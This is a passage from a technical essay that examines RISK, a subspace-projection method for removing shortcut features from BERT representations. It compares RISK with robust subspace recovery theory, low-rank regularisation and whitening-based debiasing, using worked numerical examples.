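An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The decoder is needed only during training, since the classifier receives only ẑ. Wu and Gui found that the sizes of the other layers make little difference as long as the network narrows in the middle.

### Three training losses

RISK minimises the sum of three losses:

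L = L_CE + L_recon + L_proj.

The cross-entropy loss, L_CE, is the loss used in standard fine-tuning. It is small when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, and it is the only one of the three losses that uses the labels.

The reconstruction loss, L_recon, is the squared distance between z and the decoder's reconstruction, ẑ, summed over all examples. It is meant to make the code informative. Wu and Gui justify it with the mutual information between z and ẑ, H(z) − H(z | ẑ), which is the uncertainty about z minus the uncertainty that remains once we know ẑ. If H(z) stays the same, a smaller reconstruction error means less remaining uncertainty and therefore more mutual information. But fine-tuning changes z throughout training, so BERT could also reduce the error by producing vectors that vary less.

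Being informative about z is also different from being informative about the task. If word overlap accounts for much of the variation in z, a code that includes overlap will rebuild z better than one that doesn't. Wu and Gui acknowledge that an autoencoder alone can keep shortcuts, and they add the projection loss to deal with this:

L_proj = λ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − AᵀA zᵢ‖ + λ ‖AAᵀ − I‖².

The first term adds up the distances between each vector zᵢ and AᵀA zᵢ, which is what remains of zᵢ after the Recovery Layer. The second term keeps AAᵀ close to the identity matrix I by penalizing the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The weight λ sets how much the projection loss counts relative to the other two losses.

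Each entry of AAᵀ is the dot product of two rows of A. If AAᵀ is the identity, every row therefore has length one and is at right angles to all the others. The matrix P = AᵀA is then an orthogonal projection onto the subspace that the rows span. P is symmetric, and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once:

PP = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)A = AᵀA = P.

These two properties define an orthogonal projection. (Wu and Gui write that AAᵀ should be close to a projection, but the matrix that has to be one is AᵀA.)

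Suppose that the vectors have two numbers and d is 1, so that A is a single row, (0.6, 0.8), of length one. For the point (2, 1), the code is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Multiplying the row by this code gives (1.2, 1.6), the nearest point on the line through the origin and (0.6, 0.8). The distance between the two points is 1, so this example adds 1 to the first term. If we double the row to (1.2, 1.6), the line stays the same, but the code becomes 4 and AᵀA maps (2, 1) to (4.8, 6.4), about 6.1 away. AAᵀ is now 4 instead of 1, so the penalty is (4 − 1)² = 9 before weighting.

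In this example, doubling the row also increases the first term, which suggests that the penalty may be unnecessary. Lai, Zou and Lerman (2019), in *Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, use the same projection loss and prove that if the data span the whole space and the rows of A are linearly independent, the matrix that minimises the first term already satisfies AAᵀ = I. The penalty is therefore unnecessary in theory, but they keep it because finding the exact minimum is intractable, and adding the reconstruction loss makes it even harder.

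The formula leaves some doubt about where the projection takes place. Wu and Gui use z for the [CLS] vector, but they put the Recovery Layer inside the autoencoder, where its input is the encoder's output. The zᵢ in the projection loss would then have to be that output, as it is in Lai and colleagues' formula. The location affects the geometry because an encoder with several layers can bend the space, so a flat subspace of its output can correspond to a curved surface in BERT's 768 dimensions.

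Training everything together also means the projection loss can fall in more than one way. Training can change A to turn the subspace towards the points, or change the encoder to move the points towards the subspace. It can even shrink all the encoder's outputs, which shortens every distance, while the decoder scales them back up. A low projection loss is therefore weak evidence that A has found a subspace that was already there.

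### Plain distances instead of squared distances

The usual way to fit a subspace to data is principal component analysis (PCA). It chooses the d-dimensional subspace with the smallest total squared distance to the points, which is also the subspace along which the points vary most. Squaring gives distant points a large influence, since one point at distance 10 counts as much as a hundred points at distance 1.

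Robust subspace recovery means finding a subspace that fits some of the data points (the inliers) when the rest (the outliers) may lie anywhere. Lerman and Maunu (2018), in *An Overview of Robust Subspace Recovery*, describe a popular approach called least absolute deviations. It minimises the sum of the points' unsquared distances to the subspace, so a point at distance 10 counts only as much as ten points at distance 1. The first term of RISK's projection loss is a version of this.

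Suppose we want to fit a line through the origin to twelve points. Ten lie on the horizontal axis, each at distance 1 from the origin, and two outliers lie on the vertical axis, each at distance 3. The squared distances to the horizontal axis add up to 2 × 9 = 18, and those to the vertical axis add up to 10, so PCA gives the vertical axis, which fits the two outliers. The unsquared distances to the same axes add up to 6 and 10, so least absolute deviations gives the horizontal axis, which fits the ten inliers.

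Wu and Gui call the solution the "geometric median subspace", a name that comes from a similar contrast between the mean and the median. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22, which minimises the total squared distance to the five numbers. The median is 3, which minimises the total unsquared distance and would stay the same if 100 became 1,000. The geometric median is the point that minimises the total distance to a set of points in any number of dimensions. *A Novel M-Estimator for Robust PCA* (2011) describes the extension from a point to a subspace.

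Plain distances reduce the influence of outliers but don't remove it. If the two outliers in the example were at distance 6, the totals would be 12 and 10, and least absolute deviations would also choose the vertical axis. Lai and colleagues recommend first scaling every vector to length one when outliers may be that unfavourable. In their own network, they scale the code to length one before it enters the decoder. Wu and Gui don't mention any such scaling.

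Unlike PCA, least absolute deviations has no direct solution. Lerman and Maunu note that even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast on every dataset. A common approach is to repeat PCA, weighting each point by one divided by its distance from the current subspace. If we start the example from a line at 45 degrees, the inliers get a weight of 1.41 and the outliers 0.47. The weighted squared distances then add up to 8.5 for the horizontal axis and 14.1 for the vertical one, so a single round finds the right line. If we start from the vertical axis, however, the outliers are at distance zero, so their weights become infinite and the procedure stays on that axis.

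Lerman, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery*, prove that a version of iteratively reweighted least squares that limits the weights and gradually relaxes the limit finds the right subspace from any starting point. The proof assumes that the inliers lie exactly on a subspace and that the inliers and outliers meet certain conditions. It doesn't cover RISK, which learns A by gradient descent while BERT and the encoder keep changing the points.

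Lerman and Zhang (2010), in *lp-Recovery of the Most Significant Subspace among Multiple Subspaces with Outliers*, study which subspace minimizes the sum of the points' distances to it, each raised to a power p. Setting p = 2 gives PCA, and p = 1 gives least absolute deviations, which uses plain distances. They consider data spread over several subspaces, with outliers scattered evenly in all directions. Suppose one subspace holds more points than all the other subspaces combined. If p is at most 1 and there is enough data, minimizing the sum almost certainly recovers that subspace, however large the fraction of outliers. If p is above 1 and there is more than one subspace, the method almost certainly misses it.

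Results like this are the real support for using plain distances (p = 1). Wu and Gui cite two papers from the 1980s, by Osborne and Watson and by Nyquist, as proof that p = 1 is preferable, but according to Lerman and Zhang, those papers proposed a way to compute the fit when the subspace has one dimension fewer than the whole space. Powers below 1 are robust too, but Lai and colleagues avoid them because they can create many local minima, which are solutions better than those nearby but not the best overall.

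### A layer built to find anomalies

Lai and colleagues designed the layer to find anomalies in unlabelled data, such as a few wrong pictures among image search results. They assume that normal items are more common than anomalies and have a simple structure. An encoder maps each item to a vector, a matrix A reduces the vector to d numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the item from those numbers. If A captures the structure of the normal items, the decoder rebuilds them well and the anomalies badly, so items with a large reconstruction error are likely to be anomalies.

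In one test, the researchers took 360 Reuters news articles on a single topic as the normal items and mixed in up to 324 articles on other topics. They ran similar tests on newsgroup posts and three sets of images. Their network beat the alternatives in most cases, especially when there were many anomalies. The same network without the projection loss did clearly worse, while replacing the squared reconstruction error with the plain one made little difference. This is good evidence that the projection loss helps separate unusual items from normal ones.

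RISK's projection loss uses the same formula as Lai and colleagues' loss, although Wu and Gui do not cite them. The two networks differ in several ways.

| | Network of Lai and colleagues | RISK |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Images or documents | BERT's [CLS] vectors |
| What should lie outside the subspace | Anomalous items | Shortcuts and other redundant features |
| Labels used in training | None | The task's labels |
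| Reconstruction error | Plain distance | Squared distance |
| How training balances the losses | Separate updates for each loss, with no λ | One sum, with λ tuned for each task |
| Dimension d | 10 in all main experiments | Tuned for each task |
| Use at test time | Flags items with a large reconstruction error | Predicts a label from the code |

The most important difference is what the subspace is supposed to exclude. The theory of robust subspace recovery is about preventing anomalies, which are whole data points, from pulling the subspace away from the rest. RISK is meant to keep every sentence pair and remove only part of a pair's vector, and that part may be present in a large share of the training data. The theorems about outliers don't establish whether the same loss will do this.

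Another established problem, often called robust PCA, does concern vectors that are only partly corrupted. But Lerman and Maunu note that most of its theory assumes the corruption is spread evenly across the entries of the data matrix. A shortcut such as word overlap would more likely affect the same directions in every pair that contains it, so this theory doesn't fit well either.

### The weight λ and the dimension d

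Wu and Gui chose λ and d with a grid search, training the model with many combinations of values and comparing accuracy on the challenge sets. The tuning therefore relies on some knowledge of the shortcuts, as it does for the method of Ghaddar and colleagues.

The best λ differed by task. It was 0.025 for PAWS, where small changes to it had a large effect on accuracy, and smaller for HANS. Because PAWS has longer and grammatically more complex sentences than HANS, Wu and Gui conclude that λ reflects how hard a challenge set is. But sentence complexity is a poor measure of difficulty. BERT misclassified every HANS pair that swaps subject and object, although these sentences are among the simplest in any of these datasets.

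Lai and colleagues also tested fixed weights, and their results suggest that λ is generally difficult to tune. With weights chosen on one dataset, the network usually did worse on the others than the version without λ. Careful tuning on each dataset brought it to about the same level as that version. RISK uses a single λ for both terms of the projection loss, but Lai and colleagues weighted the terms separately and found that the weight of the distance term mattered more.

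Wu and Gui report that 16 dimensions are enough to represent QQP well, 48 times fewer than the [CLS] vector has. Good accuracy with 16 dimensions doesn't show that they contain the intended features, because a linear classifier needs even fewer. With two labels, its prediction for a vector z depends only on the difference between two scores, (w₁ − w₀) · z plus a constant, so it uses a single direction. We could project the [CLS] vectors of any fine-tuned QQP model onto that direction without changing any prediction. With three labels, as in MNLI and FEVER, two directions are enough.

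The best d was smallest for PAWS, larger for HANS and largest for FEVER-Symmetric. Wu and Gui explain this order by the size of the distribution shift, the difference between training and test data. To measure the shift, they define the "bias skewness" of a dataset as its number of biased examples divided by its number of bias-free examples. The ratio r is the skewness of the training data divided by that of the challenge set. If a training set had 900 biased and 100 bias-free examples and a challenge set had 500 of each, their skewness would be 9 and 1, so r would be 9. Wu and Gui report that r is largest for QQP and PAWS, smaller for MNLI and HANS, and smallest for FEVER. This is the reverse of the order for d, and they conclude that the best subspace is smaller when the shift is larger.

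Wu and Gui give the order of the three ratios but not their values, and it isn't clear how they counted examples. HANS has equal numbers of biased and counter-biased pairs but no bias-free ones. The definition doesn't mention counter-biased examples, so applying it literally to HANS would mean dividing by zero. Wu and Gui may have counted counter-biased examples as bias-free, which would give HANS a skewness of 1. Either way, computing r requires knowing which examples contain the shortcut, so r can't help to choose d when nobody has identified a shortcut.

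Three datasets are also too few to establish a trend. Three values have six possible orders, so the best d would consistently rise or fall with r a third of the time by chance. The challenge sets for FEVER and QQP have only several hundred pairs each, so the best d is uncertain. QQP also has two labels, while the other two tasks have three, and this alone could explain why it needs fewer dimensions.

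Wu and Gui also connect d with intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of parameters needed to represent a dataset. But the intrinsic dimension of QQP depends only on QQP, whereas they chose the best d by accuracy on PAWS, so a different challenge set could have given a different value for the same training data. In ordinary robust subspace recovery, the algorithm in *RANSAC Revisited* (2025) estimates a subspace without fixing its dimension beforehand. The exact dimension may not matter much, since Lai and colleagues tried values of d from 1 to 50 and found that their results were generally stable up to 30.

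A better test of the link between d and distribution shift would use a single task. One could make several versions of MNLI that differ only in how often word overlap predicts the correct label, train RISK on each, and evaluate each model on HANS. If Wu and Gui are right, the best d should fall as the shortcut becomes more reliable in the training data.

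## When a low-dimensional subspace drops a shortcut and when it keeps it

In *Less is Better*, Wu and Gui argue that shortcuts will be "removed automatically as redundancy" because bias-free examples lack them, but they give no proof. A two-coordinate example shows that whether a shortcut is removed depends on how common it is.

### One shortcut and one direction

Suppose that every example has an intended coordinate equal to its label, which is +1 or −1. A share p of the examples, the biased ones, also have a shortcut coordinate equal to the label. (Here p is not the power of a distance.) The rest are bias-free, and their shortcut coordinate is 0. The biased examples are therefore at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), on the diagonal, and the bias-free ones are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), on the horizontal axis. We fit a single line through the origin to these points.

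If three of ten examples are biased, the distances to the horizontal axis add up to 3, because each biased example is at distance 1 from it. The seven bias-free examples are each 1/√2, or about 0.71, from the diagonal, which adds up to 4.95. Least absolute deviations gives the line with the smaller total, here the horizontal axis, and the shortcut disappears, as Wu and Gui expect. If eight of the ten are biased, the totals are 8 for the horizontal axis and 1.41 for the diagonal, so the method gives the diagonal.

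For a line at an angle θ between 0° and 45°, the average distance is p cos θ + (1 − 2p) sin θ, which is always lowest at one of the two ends. The average is p at 0° and (1 − p)/√2 at 45°, so the horizontal axis has the lower average only if p/(1 − p) is below 1/√2, which means p is below about 0.41.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which squares the distances, gives an angle that satisfies tan 2θ = 2p/(1 − p). The table compares the two methods and shows how each would score a counter-biased example at (1, −1), whose correct label is +1. The score is the example's coordinate along the fitted line, so a positive score is correct.

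| Share biased (p) | Angle, least absolute deviations | Angle, PCA | Counter-biased score, least absolute deviations | Counter-biased score, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0° | 6° | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0° | 20° | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 45° | 32° | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 45° | 41° | 0.00 | 0.09 |

At p = 0.3, least absolute deviations removes the shortcut completely, while PCA tilts about 20 degrees towards it. At p = 0.8, least absolute deviations does slightly worse than PCA. A counter-biased example scores exactly zero, so a classifier that receives only this score cannot determine the correct label.

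If we tilt the line slightly away from the horizontal axis, it moves a small distance from the bias-free examples and closer to the biased ones. PCA squares the distances, so the tilt adds almost no error for the bias-free examples while reducing it for the biased ones. With plain distances, the error for the bias-free examples grows in proportion to the tilt from the start, which holds the line in place as long as those examples are in the majority.

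The same effect keeps the line on the diagonal once it is there. For p between 1/3 and 1/2, both lines are local minima, so a small turn away from either one increases the total distance. RISK learns its projection by gradient descent, which moves in small steps, so in this range the result could depend on where training starts.

### The majority condition

For data spread over several subspaces, Lerman and Zhang's guarantee for plain distances requires one subspace to hold more points than all the others combined. In the example, more than half of the examples would have to be bias-free. The limit for p is 0.41 instead of 0.5 because their theorem covers points at distance one from the origin, while the biased examples are at distance √2. If we first scale every vector to length one, a remedy for large outliers that Lerman and Maunu describe, the limit becomes exactly 0.5. Without scaling,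 a shortcut that takes up more of the vector survives with fewer biased examples. If the shortcut coordinate were 2 instead of 1, the shortcut would survive once about 31% of the examples were biased.

*Robust Subspace Learning* (2017), the survey that Wu and Gui cite for subspace modelling, also describes the problem as having outliers in less than half of the data. Lerman and Maunu add that no algorithm can work when outliers are very common and concentrate around a subspace of their own. Biased examples are likely to concentrate this way because they share a feature.

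It is doubtful that real training data meet the majority condition, at least for QQP, where *Mind the Trade-off* found that overlap features were enough to label almost 80% of the training pairs correctly. Unlike the shortcut in the example, overlap is present to some degree in every pair. High overlap suggests "paraphrase" and low overlap suggests "not a paraphrase", so hardly any pair is bias-free.

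We can change the example so that every point has a shortcut coordinate of +1 or −1, which matches the label in eight cases out of ten. All ten points are now at distance 1 from the horizontal axis, for a total of 10. Only the two counter-biased points are off the diagonal, each at distance 1.41, for a total of 2.83. The diagonal would still fit better if the shortcut matched the label in only six cases out of ten, with a total of 5.66. The horizontal axis, which captures only the intended feature, is never the best line here, however weak the correlation. The argument that bias-free examples lack the shortcut doesn't apply, because this data has no bias-free examples.

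This makes Wu and Gui's account of QQP puzzling. They call its training set "highly biased" and conclude that a small subspace of intended features can represent it well, but the geometry gives the least reason to expect the shortcut to disappear when the training set is highly biased. If RISK does reduce reliance on overlap on QQP, something other than the majority of examples must be responsible.

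One could also change which examples count as the majority. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARLA, which gives difficult examples more weight. The method first trains a model in the standard way and runs it on held-out training examples. Each example gets a weight proportional to exp(γu), where u is the probability the model gives to wrong labels and γ sets how strongly difficult examples count. With γ = 5, an example with u = 0.9 would weigh about 55 times as much as one with u = 0.1. A weighted PCA then finds the directions along which the representations vary most.

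These weights do almost the opposite of robust subspace recovery, which reduces the influence of points that don't fit the main pattern. MARLA also retains the rest of the representation. It keeps the original classifier and learns a correction to its scores that uses only the selected directions.

Gourabathina and colleagues tested MARLA on seven datasets, including MNLI with negation as the shortcut. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute where the model does worst. When no group labels were available for tuning, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. These results are decent evidence that a few directions determined by difficult examples can be enough to correct a model's errors, but they don't show that removing the other directions would help.

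### Several different shortcuts

RISK's argument works better if there are many shortcuts and none is common. Suppose there are four, each with its own coordinate. Each shortcut appears in a separate 20% of the examples, and the remaining 20% are bias-free. By symmetry, we can limit the search for the best direction to those that weight all four shortcuts equally.

For a direction of length one, the weights are about 0.96 for the intended coordinate and 0.14 for each shortcut, so each shortcut counts about 15% as much as the intended feature. The average distance is 0.767, lower than the 0.8 for the intended axis alone, so least absolute deviations doesn't remove the shortcuts completely. But a counter-biased example for one shortcut would score 0.96 − 0.14 = 0.82, and one where all four pointed to the wrong label would still score 0.39, so the classifier would get both right.

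The bias-free examples are a small minority here, so the majority condition is sufficient but not necessary. Most of the benefit comes from the variety of the shortcuts, not from plain distances. PCA also does well, with a weight of 0.92 on the intended coordinate and 0.19 on each shortcut.

Real shortcuts may be less varied than a list of them suggests. Three of the ten rules that UNMASK found in MNLI are different measures of word overlap, and a model may well represent them along similar directions. Lerman and Zhang give an example where one subspace holds 40% of the points and two others hold 30% each. If those two are close enough together, they act almost like one subspace with 60%, and a fit with plain distances misses the subspace with 40%. Similarly, four overlap rules that each covered a different 20% of the examples could act as one shortcut that covered 80%.

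### Spare dimensions, a moving encoder and the label loss

The example allows only one direction, but RISK uses 16 for QQP, a task with two labels. With two directions, the subspace in the single-shortcut example would contain every point, so the projection loss would be zero and the shortcut would remain in full. The example with four shortcuts would need five directions for the same result. BERT's vectors contain many other features that could take up the 16 directions, so a shortcut won't necessarily be kept, but a common one may well be.

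Lerman and Maunu describe this problem in general terms. The inliers have to fill the subspace we want to recover. If they lie along a single line and we look for a plane, many planes contain that line, and the plane that also contains the outliers fits the data best. So if d is larger than the intended features require, the extra dimensions can capture shortcuts.

The example also keeps its points fixed, whereas RISK's projection loss can move points by changing BERT and the nonlinear encoder. (The version Lai and colleagues recommend avoids this by letting that loss change only the matrix A.) The loss could make the encoder shrink the shortcut coordinate until the biased examples lie on the horizontal axis, or move the bias-free examples onto the diagonal. Either change would reduce the distance to zero, and the projection loss alone doesn't determine which one happens.

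The label loss also affects the outcome, and it doesn't always favour the intended feature. Suppose the classifier starts from the horizontal axis in the first example. A slight tilt towards the shortcut raises the scores of the biased examples and barely lowers those of the bias-free ones, so the label loss falls if the overall scale of the scores stays the same. The tilt also worsens the scores of counter-biased training examples, which raises the loss, but these examples are rare in MNLI. The example therefore shows that shortcuts don't always disappear from the subspace, but we can't use it to predict what RISK will learn on a particular dataset.

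### Low effective rank as a sign of shortcuts

RISK treats shortcuts as extra content that a smaller representation can leave out. *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2022) found nearly the opposite in image models. A network that can predict most labels from an easy, reliable shortcut learns a less varied representation.

They measure this variety with effective rank. We stack the representations of n examples into a matrix with n rows and compute its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how strongly the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares s₁, s₂ and so on. The effective rank is the entropy of these shares:

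ρ = −Σᵢ sᵢ log sᵢ.

Four equal shares give ρ = 1.39, the highest possible value for four directions. Shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.71. The original definition takes the exponential of ρ, which is easier to interpret. This gives 4 and about 2, so the uneven matrix is roughly as varied as one with two equally strong directions. Ordinary rank is 4 in both cases because it counts every direction with a singular value above zero.

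Park and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut for the digit. As they raised the share of images whose colour matched the digit, the effective rank of the last hidden layer fell. The strongest few directions stayed about as strong, but the others weakened much faster than in a network trained on randomly coloured digits. They saw the same trend in a second type of network, and with photographs where each class had a typical kind of corruption.

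They then lowered the effective rank on purpose to get a helper model that relies on shortcuts. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation between coordinates i and j of the representation across a batch of examples. The rank loss is

−Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ².

Minimising this loss makes the coordinates more correlated, so they repeat much of the same information. The loss uses no labels of any kind. Park and colleagues add it to the helper's normal training loss. They then treat the training examples the helper gets wrong as probably counter-biased and give them more weight when training the main model.

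The penalty made the helper much better at finding counter-biased examples. When 95% of the digits had matching colours, a standard model misclassified only 20% of the counter-biased training images, because it had learned most of them. The helper misclassified 96% of these images, and they made up 99% of its errors.

A milder shortcut gives a more direct test of whether compression removes shortcuts. When colour matched the digit in only 60% of images, a network with standard training reached 97.8% accuracy on counter-biased images. Adding the rank loss reduced this to 38.2%, while accuracy on biased images fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. The standard network had learned to use shape, and the rank loss made it depend on colour instead.

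Park and colleagues found a smaller effect in photographs of faces. The network learned its representation without labels, and a linear classifier then predicted gender, with age as the shortcut. Applying the rank loss to the main model, which has to avoid the shortcut, reduced accuracy on counter-biased faces from 36.4% to 26.6%. Applying it only to the helper, which finds the shortcut, raised the main model's accuracy on those faces to 59.5%.

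### Whether both views can be right

The two views can both be right because limiting the number of dimensions doesn't determine which features fill them. In the first example, a single direction contains only the intended feature at p = 0.3 and an equal mixture of both features at p = 0.8. The results for coloured digits fit this pattern, since most digits had the matching colour even in the mildest case. Digit shape also varies more than colour, so it probably needs more directions. Word overlap may have a similar advantage over grammar, because a single number can express it.

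RISK's constraint is also milder than the rank loss. The rank loss pushes all coordinates towards a single direction, even for a task with ten digits. RISK only caps the number of dimensions and keeps the rows of A at right angles, so its code can remain fairly varied. Park and colleagues tested only images, so their results show that compression can amplify shortcuts, but not that RISK does so in BERT.

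*Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence supporting RISK. Its method, ElRep, adds two penalties to the last layer's representation. Penalising the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, favours low rank. Penalising the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squared entries, limits the representation's overall size and keeps the first penalty from removing useful features that correlate with each other.

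| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 70.0 | 45.0 | 58.2 |
| Frobenius penalty only | 78.0 | 43.9 | 58.9 |
| Nuclear-norm penalty only | 78.8 | 44.1 | 59.3 |
| Both penalties (ElRep) | 79.8 | 52.6 | 60.5 |

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. Waterbirds and CelebA are image datasets, and CivilComments tests whether BERT can recognise toxic comments without relying on mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. ElRep improves on standard training on all three, but low rank explains little of the gain. The Frobenius penalty alone, which doesn't specifically favour low rank, does almost as well as the nuclear norm alone. The improvement for BERT is also small compared with the variation between training runs, and Wen and colleagues took the standard-training figures from earlier papers.

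In Wen and colleagues' simulation, penalties of this kind removed shortcut features more often than intended ones, but removed many of both. The researchers generated data with known intended and shortcut features and used a simplified model in which the nuclear norm becomes a penalty on the size of each feature's weight. This penalty set 68% of the shortcut weights to zero, but also 49% of the intended ones. Adding the counterpart of the Frobenius penalty lowered these figures to 56% and 35%.

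The nuclear norm also differs from effective rank. Halving every singular value halves the nuclear norm but leaves the effective rank unchanged. In the coloured digits, Park and colleagues found that the effective rank fell as the shortcut became more reliable, but the nuclear norm hardly changed. A nuclear-norm penalty can therefore help without contradicting their account.

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on several image and synthetic datasets. Higher learning rates, which move the weights further at each training step, produced networks that relied less on shortcuts. These networks were also more compact, in that they kept more of their accuracy after many neurons were removed. Barsbey and colleagues think confident mistakes on counter-biased examples are important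 to this result because they have a large effect on training. The learning rate may therefore cause both properties, rather than compactness making the networks robust.

Their measures of compactness don't imply low rank either. One such measure is whether a few large entries account for most of a representation. If each of ten examples activated a different one of ten neurons, every vector would have a single nonzero entry, but together the vectors would have the highest possible effective rank. A network can therefore be compact in this sense and still have as many directions available for intended features as before.

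## Whitening and interpolation: changing the representation without shrinking it

Wu and Gui address shortcuts by shrinking the representation. In *Kernel-Whitening*, Gao, Dou and colleagues (2022) attribute the problem to correlation between shortcuts and intended features in BERT's sentence vectors. They make the representation isotropic, with the same variance in every direction and no correlation between coordinates. An isotropic representation has the highest effective rank possible for its size, so this approach is nearly the opposite of fitting a small subspace.

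Gao and colleagues divide the features BERT encodes into task-related ones and irrelevant ones, such as word overlap. When the two are correlated, the irrelevant features make a model overconfident in some labels. They argue that the two kinds become independent in an isotropic representation, so the classifier can learn a boundary that doesn't depend on the irrelevant features.

### Whitening ten examples

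Whitening is the standard way to make data isotropic. It starts from the covariance matrix, which has the variance of each coordinate on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means.

Take again the ten examples in which the intended coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1, and the shortcut coordinate matches it in eight cases and has the opposite sign in two. Suppose that each label has five examples, four of them biased. Both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1. Their product is 1 in the eight biased examples and −1 in the two counter-biased ones, so their covariance is 0.6. The covariance matrix, with a semicolon between its rows, is

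Σ = [1, 0.6; 0.6, 1].

The points vary most along the diagonal through (1, 1), where the two features agree, with a variance of 1.6. Along the perpendicular line through (1, −1), where the features disagree, the variance is only 0.4. Whitening takes these two directions as new axes and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation, which is 1.26 for the first and 0.63 for the second.

| Examples | Before whitening | After whitening |
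|---|---|---|
| Eight biased | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (1.12, 0) and (−1.12, 0) |
| Two counter-biased | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 2.24) and (0, −2.24) |

Both new coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0. The counter-biased examples are now twice as far from the origin as the biased ones.

Su, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Whitening Sentence Representations for Better Semantics and Faster Retrieval*, introduced this operation for BERT's sentence vectors, and it became known as BERT-whitening. They wanted the angle between two vectors to reflect how similar the sentences are. Their formula is

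z̃ = (z − μ) U Λ^(−1/2),

where μ is the mean vector, the columns of U are the new axes, and Λ holds the variances along them. On one benchmark of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, whitening raised the rank correlation with the ratings from 59.0 to 71.3 (out of 100). Keeping only the 256 axes with the largest variances gave 71.4.

Dropping axes this way is equivalent to PCA and can undo the benefit of whitening for debiasing. If we kept only one axis in the ten-example dataset, it would be the diagonal, and the counter-biased examples would all end up at zero.

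### Kernel-Whitening step by step

Whitening removes only linear correlation. If a coordinate is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, its covariance with its own square is zero, although the coordinate completely determines the square. Gao and colleagues designed Kernel-Whitening to deal with such nonlinear dependence too. It works on each training batch of 32 sentence pairs as follows:

1. **Compare vectors with a kernel.** The radial-basis kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−c‖a − b‖²), where c is a positive constant. It is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. It also equals the dot product of the two vectors after a mapping into a much larger space of nonlinear features, so a linear operation in that space can remove nonlinear dependence.
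2. **Approximate the mapping.** The kernel values for all pairs of MNLI examples would fill a matrix with more than 150 billion entries. The Nyström approximation compares each vector z with a small set S of reference vectors instead. The new representation is φ(z) = k(z, S) G^(−1/2), where k(z, S) lists the kernel values between z and the reference vectors, and G contains the kernel values among the reference vectors. The dot product of two new vectors approximates the kernel value of the original ones.
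3. **Carry information across batches.** A batch of 32 gives a poor picture of the whole dataset, so the reference set also includes stored vectors, called global features. After each batch, the method replaces the stored vectors F with αF + (1 − α)Z, where Z holds the batch's vectors and α sets how slowly F changes. With 32 stored vectors, the new representation has 64 coordinates.
4. **Choose a weight for each example.** The weights minimise the sum of the squared covariances between the new coordinates. The method uses no bias labels for this.
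5. **Train on the weighted loss.** The loss is Σᵢ wᵢ ℓ(φ(zᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss and wᵢ is the weight of example i. It updates BERT as well as the classifier.

In the ten examples, the fourth step can assign a weight of 0.625 to each biased example and 2.5 to each counter-biased one, so that both groups have a total weight of 5. The covariance between the two features is then zero, and the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Someone with bias labels would choose the same weights to balance the groups.

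This is much harder with a real batch, because the 64 coordinates form 2,016 pairs and 32 weights generally can't bring all their covariances to zero. The weights also reduce correlations between intended features, even though those correlations may be legitimate.

Despite the method's name, its formulas don't make the new representation isotropic. The new vectors of the reference set are the rows of G^(1/2), and the average products of their coordinates are proportional to the entries of G. The products of different coordinates average to zero only if all the reference vectors are far apart. Gao and colleagues mention a further linear normalisation, but weighting the examples is the only step in their formulas that directly reduces the remaining correlation.

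### What whitening cannot change

Whitening without dropping any axes is an invertible linear map, so a linear classifier can express the same rules before and after it. If u₁ and u₂ are the whitened coordinates of the ten examples, the intended feature is 0.89u₁ + 0.45u₂ and the shortcut is 0.89u₁ − 0.45u₂. A classifier can compute either one, and their correlation is still 0.6. Whitening removes the correlation between coordinates but not necessarily between features, and Gao and colleagues' argument depends on treating the two as equivalent.

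An invertible nonlinear map wouldn't change the ideal classifier's predictions either, because each label would have the same probability given the new vector as given the old one. If whitening helps, it must change which of the available rules the model learns in training.

Regularisation is one way this can happen. A common form adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite this penalty in whitened coordinates as

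Σₖ vₖ² / σₖ²,

where vₖ is the weight on whitened coordinate k and σₖ² is the variance along that axis before whitening. Low-variance directions are therefore expensive to use. In the ten examples, a weight of 1 costs 0.63 on the axis where the features agree and 2.5 on the axis where they disagree. If we train on whitened data instead, it costs 1 on both.

With a very strong penalty, a classifier trained on the original ten examples gives the shortcut 60% as much weight as the intended feature. After whitening, it gives the shortcut no weight. With almost no penalty, it doesn't use the shortcut with or without whitening, because the intended feature separates the labels perfectly.

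This result depends on the intended feature being perfectly reliable. In the example from Lin and colleagues, the intended feature matches the label 75% of the time, and the shortcut matches it 85% of the time. Under the same strong penalty, the shortcut gets 1.4 times the weight of the intended feature before whitening and 2.1 times after it, so whitening makes the problem worse.

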